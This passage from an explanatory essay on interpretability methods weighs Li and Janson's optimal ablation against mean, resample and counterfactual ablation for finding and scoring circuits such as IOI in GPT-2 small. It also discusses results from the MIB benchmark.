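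With counterfactual ablation, the search found an IOI circuit of 385 edges with a loss of 0.220. The smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable loss had about twice as many edges.

Li and Janson ran the search separately for each kind of ablation. At 1,000 edges, the circuit for optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the circuit for counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than the one for mean ablation and 88% lower than the one for resampling. The advantage was larger for smaller circuits.

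Given the proof, it is unsurprising that Li and Janson's constants gave lower losses than means and resampling. The proof doesn't strictly guarantee this result, though, because they used one constant per component for all token positions, while the other methods used different values at different positions. The constants also gave lower losses than counterfactual ablation, which is more informative because counterfactual activations, unlike the constants, can carry useful information about the prompt.

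The manual IOI circuit also looked better under optimal ablation than under the other three methods. The best circuit of the same size had a loss 29% lower than the manual circuit's under optimal ablation, while circuits with fewer edges had losses 84–85% lower under the other methods. For the manual Greater-Than circuit, the loss reductions were 42% under optimal ablation and 70–84% under the others.

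Li and Janson argue that the manual circuits probably contain the important components, since researchers based them on a detailed understanding of the model. If so, a measure that gives these circuits poor scores probably reflects spoofing, and optimal ablation is the better measure.

That argument depends on trusting the manual circuit, and the evidence for doing so is mixed. For example, the circuit did badly in the greedy completeness test. Its low loss under optimal ablation may instead be due to the fitted constants improving predictions for words other than the two names. Those predictions count towards the KL divergence, but the circuit never had to explain them.

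Li and Janson report their losses as KL divergences, which do not convert into percentages of the logit difference, so their experiments give no optimal-ablation score to compare with the 87%.

### What a fitted constant can carry

An optimal constant can carry information that all IOI prompts share, though not information that distinguishes one from another. For the invented head that writes 3 for a name at S2 and adds 1 for a repeat, the optimal constant on IOI sentences is 4, the same as the IOI average. The loss gap is therefore zero, and the head would count as unimportant under optimal ablation. Wang and colleagues rejected IOI averages for the same reason.

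Such a head is unimportant for telling IOI prompts apart, but a researcher may instead want to know how GPT-2 small detects a repeated name.

The circuit experiments partly limit this problem. Each component has one constant for all positions, so the constant can't mark the name at S2 as a repeat without also marking the other names. The constant could still help at END, where the S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Mover Heads.

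Li and Janson's example sentences mention the subject first, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". If all their prompts had this order, a constant that steered the Name Mover Heads towards the second name would always lead them to the right answer. If both orders were equally common, it would lead them to the wrong name half the time.

The constants also have many adjustable parts. A head in GPT-2 small writes through 64 dimensions and an MLP through 768, so a constant for every component amounts to more than 18,000 fitted numbers. Li and Janson considered whether this could turn ablation into a kind of fine-tuning. They argue that it shouldn't, because constants add no new computation to the model. To check, they compared optimised IOI circuits with random ones of 400 to 500 edges:

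| Ablation | Loss of random circuits | Loss of optimised circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.529 | 0.264 |
| Resample | 6.527 | 1.779 |
| Counterfactual | 4.264 | 0.191 |
| Optimal | 2.723 | 0.176 |

To save time, they fitted the constants for only 200 batches of prompts instead of the usual 10,000. This probably explains why optimal ablation has a smaller lead over counterfactual ablation here than at 1,000 edges. A smaller check suggested that longer fitting would not help the random circuits much.

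The results show that fitted constants can't make an arbitrary set of connections perform the IOI task. But a random circuit is unlikely to contain a working route through the Name Mover Heads, so this is a weak test for circuits that can copy names but can't detect which one is repeated. Those circuits are more worrying because a little information from the constants could make a large difference to their performance.

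The random circuits also did much better with optimal constants than with means. Some of that improvement may come from information that all IOI prompts share, such as the fact that a name comes next.

### Does a lower loss mean a truer account?

A fitted constant can also lower the loss by using parts of the model that normally do little. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may activate mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. They think a model is unlikely to have many such mechanisms for a complex task, because the redundancy would waste capacity.

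The IOI circuit is an awkward case for this defence. Its eight Backup Name Mover Heads contribute little until something disables the Name Mover Heads. Li and Janson's method ablates a Name Mover Head by replacing its output with the constant that gives the lowest loss, which may be one that makes the backups respond strongly. The loss would then measure how well the model can perform without the head, but it would understate the head's contribution in a normal run.

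Li and Janson's claim that the excess under other ablations is "entirely" spoofing depends on how they define the term. Their proof shows that a better constant exists, but not whether it is better because it passes less misleading information to the rest of the model, because it supplies information common to all the prompts, or because it activates a backup component. They say there may be no rigorous way to prove one measure of importance correct, and they justify theirs partly by its usefulness in applications.

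Optimal ablation also requires a new set of constants for each circuit, because the best value for one component depends on which others are ablated. ACDC tests tens of thousands of edges in turn, and refitting the constants at every step would take far too long. Li and Janson therefore had to use ACDC circuits found with counterfactual ablation when they compared the algorithms under optimal ablation.

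Refitting also gives each circuit the constants that suit it best, so no two circuits are tested in quite the same way. This would complicate the completeness and minimality tests in the original study. If the experimenter refits the constants after removing a set of heads, the new constants may make up for some of the missing heads.

### Optimal ablation in the MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues tested a simplified version of optimal ablation. Fitting the constants together with the circuit would have taken too much computation, so they fitted a constant for each component separately and kept it fixed during the search. They searched with edge attribution patching, which makes the same kind of gradient-based estimate for edges that head importance scoring makes for components.

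They ran this search with three baselines, which were activations from altered prompts, mean activations and optimal constants. The altered IOI prompts changed only the second mention of the subject, so "Nick offered a nail to" became "Bob offered a nail to". These prompts kept the first two names, unlike the original ABC sentences.

Mueller and colleagues scored each search by building circuits of many sizes and measuring the share of the logit difference that each recovered. One score is the circuits' average distance from the full model's performance, where 0 is best. The other is their average performance, where higher is better and a circuit can exceed the full model. They also trained a small model to perform the IOI task with a known circuit, and used the AUC to measure how well each search ranked the model's edges.

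| Replacement in the search | GPT-2 small: distance | GPT-2 small: performance | Qwen-2.5 0.5B: distance | Qwen-2.5 0.5B: performance | Known circuit: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered prompts | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Means | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Optimal constants | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| None (random edges) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

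On GPT-2 small, optimal constants worked no better than means for finding circuits that match the model, and altered prompts worked far better than either. Optimal constants did work much better than means for finding circuits that perform well. On Qwen-2.5, a larger model, optimal constants and means scored about the same on both measures.

Mueller and colleagues had expected altered prompts to do best across the benchmark, because they also tested the finished circuits with altered prompts. This is the dependence on method that Miller and colleagues describe. It doesn't explain all the results, since on Qwen-2.5 the circuits found with altered prompts performed no better than random ones.

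Altered prompts did slightly worse than the other two baselines on the AUC for the known circuit, which doesn't depend on the ablation used in the final test. The differences are small and come from a single model, so they are weak evidence for any of the three.

The benchmark tests only part of Li and Janson's proposal. It used constants suited to ablating one component at a time and did not test circuits under optimal ablation. It does show that the method takes a lot of compute. Mueller and colleagues excluded any method that took more than a week to run, so they left it out for their two largest models, which have 2 and 8 billion parameters.

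Li and Janson presented their method, optimal ablation, as better suited than counterfactual ablation to studying models on a larger scale. Counterfactual ablation needs pairs of prompts whose words line up position by position, which many tasks don't allow. For example, adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one position. Optimal ablation avoids this problem by using a single constant for all positions, and it works on ordinary text. It saves researchers the work of designing prompts but requires much more computation.

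### The choice of prompts comes back

Even with unlimited computation, a researcher has to choose the prompts on which to fit the constants. Suppose they used IOI and ABC sentences in equal numbers. The loss would still make sense, because it compares the ablated model with the intact one and doesn't require a correct answer. The invented head would write 4 on half the sentences and 3 on the other half, so no constant would fit both, and ablating the head would cause a loss that again reflects its role in detecting repetition.

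Every sentence in this mixture ends where a name should follow, so a constant could still supply the information that a name comes next. A researcher who wanted the task to include working that out would have to add sentences that continue in other ways. Li and Janson's method can find the least damaging constant for either set of prompts, but the researcher has to choose between the sets by asking what the circuit should explain, as Miller and colleagues recommend.
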